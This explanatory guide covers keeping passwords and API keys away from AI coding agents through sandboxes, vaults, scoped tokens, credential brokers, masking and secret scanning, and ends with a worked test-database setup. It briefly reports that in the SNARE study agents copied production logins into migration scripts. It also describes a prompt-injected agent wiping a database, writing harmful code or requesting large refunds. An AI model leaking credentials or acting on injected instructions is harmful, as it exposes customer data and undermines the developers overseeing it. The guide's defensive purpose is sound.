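Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to always run agents in sandboxes. DIGIT reports that the NCSC also wants them to count credentials and data among the things an agent could reach. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC warns against relying only on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. By that standard, deny rules are useful but also need an outer boundary, such as a sandbox.

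### Secrets supplied only at run time

OWASP advises developers to keep secrets out of the project folder and store them in environment variables, a vault service or another encrypted store. A vault gives a program its secret at startup, so the project has no secrets file for an agent to open, an indexer to upload or a worktree to copy.

This works only if the agent's environment doesn't also receive the secret. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that putting a stored secret into the environment still exposes it to code the agent writes. OWASP's advice about environment variables is therefore incomplete. A developer who loads keys into a terminal and then starts an agent there normally passes them to the agent.

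Giving the secret only to the application is safer. A launcher outside the agent's environment can fetch the password, start the application with it and return the output to the agent. The password may still reach the agent if a failed connection prints the full database address, including the password. HMCTS tells developers to assume that tool logs may be retained and to use redaction, which removes sensitive text before anyone stores or sends it. Redaction can miss a secret that appears in an unexpected form.

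The application's code must also be trustworthy, because the launcher gives it the password. If an agent wrote the application, the code it wrote has access to the password while running, even if the password never reaches the model. A person should review the code before it runs with a valuable secret.

Codex's cloud version makes secrets available only while the environment is being set up, for example to install private packages. OpenAI removes them before the agent starts, so a test that needs one after that will fail.

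Password managers now offer similar services for agents. *Secure your Codex workflows without exposing secrets* (1P_Blake, 2026), a vendor's announcement of its own product, describes a 1Password integration that gives Codex credentials when it needs them and keeps them out of the model's context. Code that the agent runs may still be able to read those credentials.

### Short-lived and narrowly scoped credentials

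Some tasks require the agent to hold a credential. OWASP recommends temporary credentials limited to the current task, and tells developers to keep production credentials and deployment keys away from agents. The NCSC also favors temporary credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC advises revoking elevated access once the task is complete.

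A short lifetime limits how long a copied credential is useful, but the agent can still read the credential and send it to the provider. A token that expires after an hour stops working even if its owner never learns of the leak, whereas most of the old leaked secrets that GitGuardian retested still worked.

An attacker could use the token within that hour, so its permissions matter too. A token that can only read one repository cannot delete a database. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced joint guidance with five other agencies and listed privilege escalation, in which a program gains more access than it should have, among the risks of AI agents (CISA, 2026).

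The service that issued the token enforces these limits whenever anyone uses the token, on any machine, so they hold even if the agent is mistaken or hostile. The main drawback is having to set up a system that issues a new token for each task. That system needs a more powerful credential of its own, which the agent must not be able to access.

### Brokers

A broker is a program outside the agent's environment that holds a key and uses it on the agent's behalf. The agent sends the broker a request without the key. The broker checks the request, adds the key, forwards the request to the service and returns the reply. The agent doesn't have the key, so it can't copy it into a source file or print it in a log. Anthropic recommends this pattern, and OpenAI advises keeping third-party credentials with a broker where possible.

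Anthropic's cloud sessions connect to GitHub through a proxy, and the virtual machine holds only a short-lived credential for that session. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the proxy checks this credential and the contents of a push, for instance to confirm that it goes to the agreed branch, before attaching the real GitHub token. Anthropic's current security documentation describes a looser check. The proxy blocks branch deletions and tag pushes, but GitHub's own rules determine which branches a session can update.

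Claude Code's local sandbox has a smaller version called masking. A sandboxed command receives a placeholder instead of the key, and a proxy substitutes the real key in requests to destinations the developer has approved. On macOS, Claude Code masks environment variables but blocks credential files completely. Developers can also mask part of a file by describing the secret's format. If nothing in the file matches the description, Claude Code by default leaves the whole file readable, so Anthropic recommends blocking the file when the description might not match the secret.

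Brokers take more work than the other controls. Most web services encrypt their traffic, so a proxy has to decrypt a request before it can add a key, which requires installing a certificate in the agent's environment. A custom tool that makes the whole call avoids the certificate, but someone has to write it. Some programs, including most database drivers, also ignore proxy settings.

A broker prevents an agent from taking a key, but the agent can still misuse the access the key provides. If the broker allows refunds of any size, a hijacked agent can request a large one. The broker therefore needs rules about which actions it permits, as well as which services it contacts.

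### Scanning, push protection and rotation

Scanning, push protection and rotation help developers catch a leak before it spreads or limit the damage afterwards, but they don't restrict what an agent reads.

Defra, the British environment department, tells its developers to scan AI output for secrets before committing it and to keep automatic scanning on in their build system. Scanning before the commit can keep a secret out of the Git history, so nobody has to rewrite the history later. The build system's scan can catch a secret if someone forgot the first scan, but by then the secret has already left the laptop.

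GitHub's push protection works between these two stages and can keep a key off GitHub, but the key is already in the local commit history, where an agent can still read it.

These checks miss secrets in formats they don't recognise, and they don't examine what an agent sends to its provider.

Rotation deals with credentials that have already leaked. OpenAI advises rotating credentials regularly and revoking them immediately if exposure seems likely. If an agent has read a production key, rotating it is a sensible precaution even without evidence of misuse. The new key should be stored where the agent can't read it, or the next session could expose it too.

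### Does strict isolation stop agents from testing code?

Developers can reasonably object that an agent in a restricted environment can't do its job. NVIDIA explains that agents working from tests need to create and run code to observe the results. An agent that can't run the tests can't check whether its change works.

Anthropic's troubleshooting advice supports the objection. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database drivers can't connect from it. On macOS, Git can't reach a remote over SSH, a common way to log in. Anthropic usually recommends exempting the affected command, which then runs with the developer's full access. If a team exempts every command that causes trouble, the sandbox may protect little.

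Developers can isolate the whole development environment and let the agent work freely inside it. Docker Sandboxes do this by giving each agent its own small virtual machine, where it can install packages, run services and build containers without access to Docker on the developer's machine. Other virtual machines can do the same with more setup.

Isolation can also make agents faster to work with. Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking for approval, because the operating system limits the damage they can do. OpenAI says it runs Codex internally in a mandatory sandbox, with a network policy that allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It says Codex can still complete common workflows. However, OpenAI is reporting on its own product, and its projects may be easier to isolate than another team's.

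The objection still holds for bugs that appear only with a live outside service. A broker or a temporary credential for a test account can sometimes give the agent the one connection it needs. Most tests need a working database, but it rarely has to be the production one.

### A database password for tests

Suppose an online shop keeps its production database password in the project's .env file, and its tests read the password from there. Any agent that runs the tests can also reach customers' orders. Blocking the file would protect the password but break the tests. The team wants the agent to run the tests without access to the production database.

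The team first replaces the production password and stores the new one in a vault that only the deployment system can use. Agents may have read the old password, and it may be in the commit history, but it no longer works.

The team then creates a test database with invented customer records and a password that works nowhere else. The agent may read this password, print it in an error message or send it to its provider. The password would be of little use to an outsider, who couldn't connect to the test database and would find no real data there even if they could.

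By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can't connect to a database running outside the sandbox on the same laptop. On macOS, a setting allows the connection, but it also gives the commands access to every other service on the laptop's local network address. The setting has no effect on Linux, where Anthropic suggests running the test command outside the sandbox, which leaves it with no file or network limits. Codex also blocks local connections by default, but a developer can allow them.

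To avoid these exceptions, the team puts the agent, the code and the test database in one virtual machine. The code is a fresh clone of the project, so the old .env file and other uncommitted files stay on the laptop. The virtual machine can connect to the model provider, the package registry and a broker for Git, but not to the production database.

| Item | Where it is | What the agent can do |
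|---|---|---|
| Production password | In the vault, for the deployment system only | Nothing |
| Test password | In the virtual machine | Read it and use it on invented data |
| Real Git token | In the broker | Push to its own branch through the broker, but not read the token |
| Credential for the model provider | In the virtual machine | Possibly read it, so the team limits its permissions and spending |

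Before relying on this setup, the team checks from inside the virtual machine that the tests pass and that a connection to the production database fails.

In the *SNARE* study, agents copied production logins into migration scripts. An agent can't do that here because the virtual machine doesn't contain a production login. Prompt injection could still lead the agent to wipe the test database or write harmful code on its branch. The team can rebuild the database in a few minutes, but harmful code is more serious because the deployment system will eventually run the agent's code with the production password.

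A person therefore reviews every change before deployment, including changes to tests and build scripts, and the agent has no access to deployment logs. If a migration fails only on real data, a developer investigates it on a separate system. The developer can remove any passwords or customer details from the error message and then pass it to the agent.
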